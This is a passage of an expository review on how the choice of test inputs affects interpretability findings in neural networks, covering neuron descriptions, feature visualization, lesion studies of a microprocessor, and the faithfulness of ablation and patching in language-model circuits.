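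Agreement between datasets rules out only mistakes that would make the chosen datasets disagree. A neuron that seems to respond to dates in novels, encyclopedias and web forums may still respond more strongly to something in computer code, and researchers will find this out only if they think to include code.

One could instead pool many kinds of text from the start. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses the Pile, a training corpus assembled from many smaller datasets, to study neurons that predict one particular next token. It argues that using the Pile may avoid the BERT illusion, partly because the top examples for each neuron came from at least two of the smaller datasets, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

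This appears to be a serious concern in BERT. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each neuron's top ten activations across every pair of corpora. In 62% of cases, all ten top sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other, so a researcher who pooled the two corpora and read the ten best examples would have seen sentences from only one. The pooled list would look as clean as before and could be just as misleading. Reading the lists separately, or sampling from the whole range of activations as Cammarata and colleagues did with their curve detector, avoids this particular problem.

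*NeuronScope* (2026) tries another fix on three newer open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B). It gathers strongly activating passages from both chat logs and web pages, and it allows a neuron to have several meanings, so no single explanation has to fit every passage. But it can list only the meanings that appear among the strongly activating passages from those two sources.

### Evidence from newer language models

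*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports what may be the closest recent counterpart to the BERT experiment. The researchers studied latents, the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, for two open language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. A language model wrote a short description of each latent from text that activated it, and a language model then scored the description by how well it predicted the latent's activations on other text. The researchers repeated this with the Pile, general web pages, Wikipedia and computer code.

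Latent 4081 in Apertus-8B looks much like neuron 221. It was described as responding to titles and headings on the Pile, the ends of phrases on web pages, passive constructions on Wikipedia, and assembly language (low-level computer code) on the code corpus. The descriptions of latent 7223 in Pythia-160M were much more consistent. It appeared to respond to bacteria, diseases and infections in ordinary text and to computer viruses in code. For this latent, the extra corpora improved the explanation, because "infection or virus in a broad sense" fits all four, and a researcher who had read only medical text would probably have missed the computer viruses.

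Some of the descriptions may reflect the corpus more than the latent. Another Apertus latent, 63699, received nearly the same description as 4081 on the Pile and again on code, although the two differed on the other corpora. Similarly, a few unusual Quora questions filled the lists for many BERT neurons. This interpretation is based on only a handful of examples, which the researchers chose as illustrations.

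Some of the disagreement arises even when the corpus stays the same. Van der Ben and colleagues also repeated the procedure with new examples from the same corpus and measured how consistently latents kept their scores, where 1 means perfect consistency and values near zero mean almost none. For one scoring method on Apertus-8B, consistency was 0.41 across corpora but only 0.07 across repeated draws from one corpus. For another method on Pythia-160M, both figures were close to zero. The scores were therefore about as unstable, or more so, when the corpus stayed the same. A researcher who sees a latent's score change between Wikipedia and the Pile can't assume that the corpus is responsible, because another draw from the Pile might have changed it just as much.

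Some of this noise affects the scores and not the descriptions. In one case, five draws produced almost identical descriptions of algebraic equations, but the scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues also note that a latent may be specific to one kind of text, in which case a difference between corpora is a finding, not an error. This strengthens the sceptics' case in one way, because if the best short description of a latent depends on the text it receives, the question of what it detects may have no answer until somebody specifies the text.

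Descriptions can also fail when researchers use them to write new inputs. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a latent that a public database described as responding to instructions for web development. Texts written to fit that description did not activate it at all. The paper uses this example to promote its own method, which described the latent more narrowly, in terms of the programming language Dart. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) runs a related test without descriptions. A language model writes new texts that resemble a latent's activating examples, and the researchers count how many also activate it.

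The choice of inputs can affect which neurons researchers pick out. Earlier work had found that activity in under 0.1% of a language model's neurons predicts when it will give a false answer to general-knowledge questions. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, looked for such neurons in six domains, including law, finance, science and computer code, using five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a classifier to predict errors from neuron activity in one domain, then tested it in all six. On average, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer received a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one was 0.783 within the training domain and 0.563 in other domains. Guessing would give 0.5. A researcher who tested only general-knowledge questions could therefore have mistaken a detector that barely works in other domains for a general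 one.

Vaddi and Vaddi's evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that different domains involve different neurons. Their tasks ask for different things, such as judging the tone of financial news or spotting security flaws in code, and the researchers count any wrong answer as a hallucination. Each classifier also had to choose from at least 322,000 neuron measurements using about 1,000 questions. When the researchers retrained a classifier with a different random seed, the two sets of chosen neurons shared on average only 47% of their combined members. So the classifiers may have failed on other sets of questions partly because they learned accidental patterns in their training questions. Either way, success on one set of questions poorly predicted success on another.

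### Declaring the inputs

Some researchers accept that they must choose inputs and try to make the choice explicit. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) studied how OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model for writing code, responds to 188 elements of the programming language Python, such as the "for" loop. Wilam wrote a program that generates test prompts and logs every choice it makes. It draws variable names, length, nesting and neighbouring statements at the rates found in a public collection of 253,398 Python files. This varies the code around the loop, which handwritten prompts hold fixed, and still controls it, which is not possible with samples of real code. A neuron's reading is its average response to the loop minus its average response to the word "for" in other roles, such as inside a comment.

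Wilam generated the whole set of prompts twice and used the disagreement between the two sets of readings as a unit of noise. Changing the mixture of surroundings, for instance by giving more weight to some kinds of code than to others, moved the readings by a median of 2.34 units. The shift was within one unit for only 4 of the 188 elements. The choice of mixture therefore had a real effect, but most of the pattern across neurons survived. The two original sets of readings had a median similarity of 0.986, where 1 means an identical pattern, and a shift of 2.34 units corresponds to a similarity of roughly 0.92.

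The choice between two uses of Python's "for" mattered much more. The word appears in ordinary loops and in comprehensions, which are a compact way of building a list. For each use, Wilam selected the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly. The two groups overlapped by about 25%, compared with 87% for two sets of loop prompts and 5% for random groups. A researcher looking for the neurons that respond to "for" would therefore name mostly different ones depending on which use the examples contained. These results come from a single model, and Wilam acknowledges that the method can measure only concepts that somebody has already named.

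Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, take a more mathematical approach. They consider methods that begin with a list of candidate concepts and choose the one that best matches a neuron's activity on a set of images. In the simplest case, the match is the share of images on which the neuron is active exactly when the concept is present. Suppose that there are n images, drawn independently at random, and |C| concepts on the list. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured match for every concept on the list then differs from its true value by no more than

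√( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

With 10,000 images, 1,000 concepts and δ set to 0.05, this comes to 0.023. The chosen concept's match can therefore be at most 0.046 worse than that of the best concept on the list. This guarantee is useful, and it gets tighter as n grows, so it helps that testing more images takes little computing.

The "true value" in this guarantee is the value for the population of images the researchers sampled from. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model with a neuron that supposedly detects cloudy areas in the lung but actually responds to markings from a particular hospital. If every X-ray of a cloudy lung in the collection had those markings and no X-ray of a clear lung did, both explanations would fit the neuron's responses equally well, and adding images from the same collection would never show which was right. Yan and colleagues also suggest repeating the analysis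 on random resamples of the dataset to see how often the answer changes. This can reveal an explanation that depends on a few images, but not one that depends on what the whole dataset lacks. They experimented only on models that process images.

### What a million inputs can show

Researchers have to choose which inputs to test because there are too many to run them all. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive 50,000²⁰, or about 10^94, different inputs of just 20 tokens. BERT's vocabulary is smaller, at 30,522 entries (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023, *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*), but that still allows about 5 × 10^89. Nearly all of these inputs are gibberish, so these figures exaggerate the difficulty somewhat. But even if only 20 tokens made sense at each position, there would be about 10^26 sensible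 inputs, and running them at a million a second would take over three trillion years.

Nobody needs to run every input to learn something about most of them, though. Suppose that a model does something undesirable on a fraction p of its inputs, and that researchers run n inputs drawn independently at random. The probability that they never see the behaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with seeing nothing, set this probability to 5%:

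(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If n random inputs show no sign of a behaviour, researchers can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. This limit is the rate p at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no sign of the behaviour in n inputs, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

The size of the input space doesn't affect this calculation. A thousand clean runs give a bound of 3 in a thousand whether there are 10^26 possible inputs or 10^94. Full access to a model, or even the ability to easily run it many times, therefore provides a great deal of information about its common behaviour. A neuroscientist who can show an animal only a few thousand images can't get comparable information.

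For rare behaviour the bound is much less reassuring. A million clean runs are still compatible with a rate of 3 in a million, which would mean 3,000 cases in a billion uses. To lower the bound to 3 cases, researchers would need a billion clean runs. They also have to recognise the behaviour when it occurs. If a model gives subtly bad advice and nobody has thought to check for that, the run will count as clean.

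The bound also applies only to the kind of input that researchers sampled. Suppose that 0.1% of real requests are in a language that the test set lacks, and that the rest resemble the test set. A million clean runs provide no information about the requests in that language. The model could fail on all of them, which would mean a million failures in a billion uses instead of 3,000. Running another billion inputs from the same test set would not lower this number, so somebody has to notice that the language is missing and add it.

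## Whether generated inputs can replace chosen ones

When researchers optimise an input, the network's weights determine the direction of the search. If researchers could rely on such inputs, they would depend much less on having already collected the right images or sentences. The optimists' claim that some check will expose a mistake would then look much stronger.

### How the search works

The search relies on a gradient, which is a list of how much the unit's activation would change if each number in the input rose slightly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 such numbers. Someone with the weights can compute the whole list at once by working backwards through the network's arithmetic, whereas a neuroscientist would have to nudge each pixel separately and record the cell again. The basic procedure is:

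1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the network on it and compute the gradient of the chosen unit's activation with respect to every pixel.
3. Change each pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

For most of their images of what InceptionV1's units respond to, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, used 2,560 steps.

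The unit that adds x₁ and x₂ shows why the method is attractive. One researcher's dataset always had x₂ at 1, so the unit seemed to detect only x₁. Raising either number raises the activation, so a search that starts from x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 pushes both to their limit of 10. The researcher learns that x₂ matters without having suspected it beforehand.

In real image networks, this plain version usually fails. The search produces what *Feature Visualization* calls a kind of neural network optical illusion, an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that the unit responds to strongly. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network go wrong. The same artefacts still appear in *Probing the Probes* (2025). Depth seems to be part of the cause. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), plain optimisation gave clear pictures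 for the early layers of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the gradient passes through few layers.

For deeper units, researchers therefore search for the input x that maximises

a(x) − λR(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

### How the researcher's choices return

The penalty can undo what the search achieved. Suppose the researcher studying the adding unit regards any x₂ far from 1 as unnatural, because the dataset contains nothing else, and sets R to (x₂ − 1)². The search now maximises x₁ + x₂ − λ(x₂ − 1)². It still pushes x₁ to 10, but it stops raising x₂ once the extra penalty cancels the extra activation, which happens at

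x₂ = 1 + 1/(2λ)

With λ at 5, x₂ stops at 1.1, and the unit again seems to detect only x₁. With λ at 0.05, the formula gives 11, so x₂ reaches its limit of 10. The unit is the same in both cases, so the results differ only because of the researcher's assumption about what a natural input is.

Researchers who optimise an input image can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which removes noise but also removes genuine edges. They can also shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can grow. A stronger constraint is a learned prior, which restricts the search to images that a separate generative model considers realistic. Learned priors produce the images that look most like photographs, but it may be unclear which parts came from the network under study and which from the prior. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert place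 these methods on a spectrum from unconstrained search to picking examples from a dataset. Moving towards the dataset makes the images more realistic but brings back the risk of misleading correlations.

Recent methods still face this trade-off. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for text prompts that make Stable Diffusion generate images that activate the chosen neurons, so it can't find a stimulus that Stable Diffusion wouldn't generate. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that prompts lose information, especially for units inside a network, and that hand-designed penalties may introduce biases. The alternative it proposes for keeping images natural still requires a model of what natural images are like.

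The input that the search finds also depends on where it starts. Suppose a unit outputs whichever of x₁ and x₂ is larger. If the search starts at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, a slight rise in x₂ changes nothing, so the search raises only x₁ and ends at x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 2. If it starts at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, it ends at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 10. Both runs reach the highest possible activation, so neither result shows that the search missed the other input.

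One remedy is to optimise several images together and reward them for differing from one another. This corrected a wrong impression of one InceptionV1 unit. Its ordinary optimised image had eyes and looked like the top of a dog's head, but some of the varied images had no eyes, and the unit responded mostly to the texture of fur. A photograph of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur also activated it. Olah's later rule, that a complete dog's head in the image means the neuron detects heads, is therefore risky when applied to a single image. Rewarding variety can also add unrelated details, and *Feature Visualization* gives eyes as an example.

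Somebody also has to choose what to maximise. It could be one neuron at one position, the same filter at every position, a whole layer, or the network's score for a category such as "candle". Maximising a category's score gives different results from maximising its probability, because the easiest way to raise the probability of "candle" is often to make every other category less likely. The extra curve detectors that Gorton found span several neurons, so optimising an image for each neuron in turn would not have isolated them. According to the 2017 article, its authors had almost no idea how to select meaningful combinations of neurons.

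### What people learn from optimised images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether these images help people predict what a unit will do. Participants saw reference images for a unit in InceptionV1 and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images as references and 92% with photographs. Guessing would give 50%, and participants without references did little better than that. Correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Photographs again helped more in a second experiment with 23 people, in which experts did no better than lay participants.

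One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test also uses photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly supposed to tell people how units behave on natural inputs. That is reasonable for everyday use, but it limits what the experiment can show about choosing what to test a network on. Optimised images are supposed to help most with inputs that the dataset lacks, and no trial included one, because the reference and test photographs all came from ImageNet.

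The follow-up looked at cause and effect, where optimised images should have an advantage. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, showed people two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a square patch covering a different place. In one copy the patch was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. Someone who knows that the unit responds to a dog's eye, for example, should be able to pick the right copy. The study recruited 323 people online and used 50 in each condition.

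| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimised images | 67–68% |
| Photographs, mixtures of both, or partly blurred photographs | 66–67% |

The optimised images helped a little, but no more than the photographs did. The task was hard even for the two lead researchers, who performed much like the other participants. These results are evidence about what people can learn from the images, which may contain causal information that nobody manages to use. They also cover only one version of the method and one network from 2014.

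*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) presents a newer method that produces much more recognisable images, but the method uses the dataset again to do so. The paper compares it with two older methods on ResNet50, a later image classifier. ResNet50 put the older methods' images in the intended category only 21% and 29% of the time, compared with 99.9% for VITAL's. CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text, recognised the intended category in 67% of VITAL's images, compared with 7% and 13% for the older methods and 69% for real photographs. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images also scored higher for clarity and for resemblance to photographs that activated the same neuron.

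VITAL adjusts an image until the activations in selected layers have roughly the same spread of values as they do for a set of reference images, rather than searching for the highest activation. For a category, the references are random training images from that category. For a neuron inside the network, they are the pieces of training images that activate it most. Görgün and colleagues also give more weight to activations that contribute to the target neuron, so that the grass behind an animal doesn't appear in the generated image merely because it was in the photographs. This weighting is sensible, but it can only select from what the reference images contain. If every reference had x₂ at 1, VITAL's objective would not favor an image with x₂ at 10.

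### What the strongest input reveals about the others

Even a perfect search would find only the top of the unit's range. For example, two units could each receive a number between 0 and 10. The first outputs that number unchanged. The second outputs 0 until the number reaches 9.9, then climbs steeply to 10. Both have their lowest output at an input of 0 and their highest at an input of 10, so optimisation would give identical results. But for an input of 9, the first outputs 9 and the second outputs 0.

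Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Don't trust your eyes*. They suppose that a researcher knows a unit's lowest and highest activations and exactly which inputs produce them. The researcher can then guess the midpoint for every other input and be wrong by at most half the range. For an arbitrary neural network, no method of using the optimised inputs can guarantee a smaller error, or even correctly predict every time whether a new input's activation will be nearer the top or the bottom. Knowing that the unit's activation never decreases as its inputs rise doesn't help. Such guarantees are possible for a straight-line function of a single number, but that is far simpler than anything in an image network.

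This result concerns the worst case and doesn't show that real units are this hard to predict. Participants who saw optimised images predicted activations far better than chance. A similar argument would apply to any finite collection of photographs, since an arbitrary function can do anything on untested images. Optimised images support predictions only together with an assumption about how the unit behaves between its extremes, and that assumption needs separate evidence.

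Geirhos and colleagues also checked whether InceptionV1 processes optimised images the same way it processes photographs. They used images optimised for units in the last layer, where training has assigned each unit a known category. For every earlier layer, they compared the activations for an optimised image of a cat, for example, with those for real cat photographs. A similarity score of 1 meant the two were as similar as photographs from the same category, and 0 meant they were as similar as photographs from different categories. The score was close to 0 through about the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

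An optimised cat and a photographed cat can therefore activate the same final unit by largely different routes. A researcher who studied the optimised image to learn how the network recognises cats might describe a route the network seldom uses for photographs. The finding matters less for units near the input, such as the curve detectors, because the routes have fewer earlier layers in which to diverge. It also comes from one network and one way of making the images. Geirhos and colleagues showed separately that someone able to alter a network can make its optimised images show almost anything, with little or no effect on how it handles photographs.

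They recommend using optimised images to explore rather than confirm, and always alongside other evidence, as Cammarata and colleagues did with the curve detectors.

### Why text is harder

A gradient-based search can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't change a word by a similarly small amount because a language model receives tokens from a fixed list. No token lies a small step from "song" in the direction the gradient indicates.

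Baeumel and colleagues dealt with this by dropping the requirement that the input be a word. They placed one adjustable input between BERT's usual start and end markers, and let the search mix all the entries in BERT's vocabulary in any proportions. They ran the search for 924 neurons, with 5,000 steps each. The resulting vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the most effective single word for each neuron.

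The vectors meant very little to a human reader. The average similarity between an optimised vector and its nearest word was 0.12, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. For comparison, "sofa" scores 0.67 with "couch" and 0.15 with "unit". For one neuron in the last layer, the nearest words were "contradictory", the name of a family of beetles, and "conflicting". Across neurons, the nearest word was almost never the one that activated the neuron most.

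Baeumel and colleagues conclude that explanations based on words miss most of what a neuron can do, because words reach only about 3% of its potential activation. But BERT never receives these mixed vectors in ordinary use, so the other 97% may have little to do with how it processes language. The comparison also used words in isolation, and a neuron might respond much more strongly to a word in a sentence.

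Optimising for 250 to 450 neurons at once gave more readable results, with vectors close in meaning to real words. However, each group consisted of the neurons that a particular word activated most when run through BERT, so someone had to choose that word before the search began.

The alternative is to search only among real tokens. Baeumel and colleagues describe an earlier study that did this in a small model by forcing the search to settle on actual words. One can also start with a real text and replace its tokens. A text of 20 BERT tokens has about 610,000 possible single replacements, so trying them all at every step would be slow, but one can use the gradient to pick a shortlist to run through the network. A user could type any of these candidates, though many would still be gibberish. Adding a penalty on improbable text would mean choosing R again, since another model would have to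 estimate how probable each text is.

### Optimised stimuli for real neurons

Neuroscientists have also used optimised images. Geirhos and colleagues cite three studies from 2019, led by Walker, Bashivan and Ponce respectively. Nobody can compute the gradient of a living cell, so researchers have used two substitutes.

One way to generate test inputs for a brain is to record its responses to a set of images, fit an artificial network to predict those responses, and optimise a new image on that network as a stand-in for the brain. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes earlier work in which such images activated neurons in macaque V4, a later visual area. It extends the approach to models of human brain scans, generating images for brain regions and for single voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures.

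The other substitute is an evolutionary search on the brain itself. The experimenter shows a batch of images, keeps those that produce the strongest responses, makes altered versions of them and shows those next. This needs no model of the neuron, but it takes many repeated measurements.

Researchers can now optimise inputs for biological neurons as well as artificial ones, though Olah doubts that using a model as a stand-in for the neuron provides the same evidence of cause and effect. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, he points out that an image optimised on a model might contain something that excites the model but that the biological neuron doesn't need. An evolutionary search avoids this objection because the real neuron's responses guide it.

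Results from real neurons suggest that the models standing in for them are useful but imperfect. Victor notes that models have predicted how synthesised images can drive activity beyond the range that natural images produce, but he also cites substantial discrepancies between the models and real V4 neurons on such images. Even a strong response from the real cell doesn't show that the cell needs every part of the image.

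Without that final test on a brain, the evidence is much weaker. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimised an image using a model that predicts human brain activity. The model predicted that the image would activate a face-selective region about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face. The paper attributes this to the tuning of the video network that supplies the model's inputs, and says that the model isn't treating the image as a face in any everyday sense. The prediction may be right, but checking it would require measuring the region's response in a person looking at the image.

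A stand-in also depends on the images someone chose for fitting it. Suppose that a real neuron added x₁ and x₂, and that x₂ was 1 in every recording. A model that ignored x₂ could then fit the recordings as well as one that used it. Whether the optimised stimulus had a high x₂ would depend on which model the fitting procedure produced, whereas a search on the artificial unit would use the unit's actual weights.

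## Whether exact interventions escape the choice of inputs

Recordings and optimised inputs show what makes a unit active, but a unit can be active during a behaviour without contributing to it. To test whether it contributes, a researcher can set, remove or swap the unit's value and see how the output changes. This should catch some mistakes that recordings can't. But the researcher still has to choose which input to run the altered network on and which change in the output to look for.

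### Removing every transistor from a processor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand completely. It was the processor in the Apple I computer, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's early games console. Another team had photographed the 6502 under a microscope, traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, and written a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record the state of every transistor at every moment and disable any of them. They chose three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each as if it were an animal's behaviour.

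To imitate brain lesions, they jammed each transistor in the "on" state, one at a time, and checked whether the game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| Two games fail to start | 200 |
| One game fails to start | 186 |

(These counts add up to 3,511, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.)

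Removing any one of the 186 transistors in the last row makes one particular game fail while the other two still start. The intervention was exact and this result is true. From it, a neuroscientist might report that some of these transistors are specialised for Donkey Kong, a finding Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding binary digits, and none of them is specialised for any game. The mistake is to infer what a transistor is for from what happens in three games.

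The list of apparent specialists also depends on which games the researcher compares. Someone who had tested only Donkey Kong would have found at least 1,560 transistors that it can't start without. Adding the other two games cuts the candidates to 186 at most, and a fourth game would probably remove more. The choice of output matters too. A transistor that a game needs only after the first frame, perhaps to update the score, would be counted as one of the 1,565 that do nothing.

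Jonas and Kording also plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single smooth peak like that of an orientation-tuned cell in V1. The five shown in the paper have no direct role in setting a pixel's brightness, and their tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game. They had used Space Invaders for this test because it sampled the range of brightness most evenly, so even the game best suited to the test produced misleading tuning.

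The study supports the sceptics in one way, since Jonas and Kording write that all their experiments were "limited by us only using these games to probe it". The simulation was also too slow for anyone to play the games properly, so it ran only ten seconds of each, with nobody at the controls.

But Jonas and Kording also say that the lesions would have been far more meaningful if they had controlled exactly what code the processor was running, for example by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. Suppose one short program only adds numbers and another only copies them. A transistor that stops the first program but not the second is probably involved in adding, and a researcher could check this on hundreds of other short programs. Jonas and Kording kept to the games partly because neuroscientists have no such control over an animal. Researchers do have this control over an artificial network,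 so the failure of the lesion study is weaker evidence against full access than it first seems. They still need to know that addition is worth testing, however. Jonas and Kording remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known the processor had them, so designing good inputs depends on already having the right concept.

### What a single intervention measures

Researchers who study language models mostly use two kinds of intervention. Ablation removes a component's contribution. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value on a different prompt. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt, then on an altered prompt that calls for a different answer, and then repeats one of these runs with a single activation replaced by its value from the other. If the answer changes, that activation carried information that the answer depended on.

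The result depends on the replacement value. For example, in the dataset where x₁ runs from 0 to 10 and x₂ is always 1, the unit that adds x₁ and x₂ normally outputs 9 on the input x₁ = 8, x₂ = 1. A researcher might want to know how much x₁ contributes to that output.

| Replacement for x₁ | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 8 |
| Its average over the dataset, 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Its value on another input, 6 | 7 | 2 |

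Every row is exact. The effect also changes with the input. For example, when x₁ is 2, substituting the average raises the output by 3. Researchers therefore usually report an average effect over a set of prompts.

Now suppose the researcher does the same for x₂. Its value is 1 on every input in the dataset, so replacing it with its average or with its value on another input changes nothing. Setting it to zero lowers the output by only 1. The researcher would conclude that the unit depends almost entirely on x₁, the same mistake that the recordings led to.

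An input can also make a component seem unimportant by making it redundant. The unit described earlier outputs the larger of x₁ and x₂. If both are 10, removing either one leaves the output at 10, so neither seems to matter. But if x₁ is 10 and x₂ is 2, removing x₁ lowers the output to 2.

Always substituting zero would not solve the problem. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that zero is an arbitrary value that can push a model far outside its normal range. Averages and swapped values keep the model closer to normal, but they delete only the information that varies across the dataset. That is useful for studying a narrow task while ignoring, say, general grammar.

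Miller and colleagues found that two types of ablation give different results in a tiny language model whose weights were compiled from a known program. The program reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection in the model supplies only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Ablating it with zeros breaks the model, while swapping in its value from another input has no effect. So even when the program is known, whether this connection belongs to the mechanism depends on the type of ablation chosen.

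### When the average hides most of the inputs

Suppose that a researcher thinks a component helps a model pick the right name in a sentence. The researcher ablates it on 100 prompts and measures how far the model's preference for the right name falls. On 30 prompts it falls by 10 points, and on the other 70 it rises by 2. The average effect is

(30 × 10 − 70 × 2) / 100 = 1.6

The average supports the hypothesis and, at almost three standard errors above zero, would pass an ordinary significance test. Yet the hypothesis is false for 70% of the prompts, where the component hinders the model. Testing more prompts of the same kinds would only estimate the misleading average more precisely. With 10,000 prompts, the average would be about 29 standard errors above zero.

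The sign of the average depends on how often each kind of prompt occurs. The average is zero when one in six prompts needs the component. If those prompts made up 10% of the set instead of 30%, the average would be −0.8, and another researcher would report that the component does harm, even though neither researcher had made a measurement error.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that ablation and patching support claims about how an edit changes some measure over a set of prompts. They argue that claims about what the model would have done on a particular prompt under an unobserved intervention are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. But a researcher who has the weights can often perform the missing intervention, so this limit matters most for the prompts and edits that nobody thinks to try.

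The most studied circuit in a language model shows how much an average can conceal. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". In 2023, a team led by Wang proposed a circuit for this task, known as indirect object identification. They tested it by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring its faithfulness, the share of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" that remained. Faithfulness averaged 87%, where 100% would mean that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model.

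Miller and colleagues found that the score changed with details that look minor. It was consistently higher when the sentence introduced John first than when it introduced Mary first. Some other ways of ablating gave scores above 100% or below zero. The score also depended on whether preferences were averaged before or after they were converted to percentages. Suppose the full model's preference is 10 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit alone gives 8 and 3. Averaging the preferences first gives 5.5 for both, a score of 100%, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. Taking percentages first gives 80% and 300%, which average to 190%.

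Similarly, the real circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. On a few prompts, its faithfulness score reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues advise researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, think this kind of variation is largely harmless. The extreme scores tend to occur when the full model has hardly any preference. If its preference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the score is 10,000%, but only because the divisor is so small. This explains the most extreme values well, but it seems less able to explain a steady gap between two word orders. Such a gap suggests that the circuit describes some sentences better than others.

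### Explanations that fail on other prompts

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how far explanations carry over to new inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, they replaced part of a model with a simpler version and compared the two. They trained small language models to match brackets. These models contain attention heads, components that determine which earlier parts of the text the model draws on. To simplify one head, they kept only the few main dimensions of the numbers it uses for this, and chose those dimensions using 1,000 training sequences.

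The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets, even with as few as four dimensions. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often made different predictions, so anyone who studied it would have underestimated the original. A different simplification, which used no data and made the head attend only to the position it weighted most, did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training, so studying it would have led to an overestimate.

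Friedman and colleagues also trained larger models on Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but there was no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting. The problem therefore appeared clearly with only one of the two kinds of unfamiliar input. They compare this with research on the retina, where some cells respond only to an object that moves differently from its background. Earlier studies could not have revealed this because they used bars and grids.

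A circuit found on one version of a task can also fail on another version of the same task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied four tasks in three language models. They wrote several versions of each task that differed in complexity, sentence structure or subject matter, found a circuit for each version, and tested it on the others. In 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, each circuit worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did.

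The largest failures that Rai and colleagues describe came from a task in which the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must say what one box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the first object on the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object, though a person would call both the same task. Changing the prompts doesn't always break a circuit, since circuits for continuing a repeated sequence worked in both directions in all nine pairs.

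Using more varied prompts to find one circuit doesn't necessarily help. Rai and colleagues looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using equal numbers of addition problems and box questions. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as circuits found for each task separately. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the model evidently handles the two tasks differently. The mixed circuit had combined parts of both. A researcher who treated the mixture as one task would not have learned from the high score that two mechanisms were involved.

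### Different circuits, same computation

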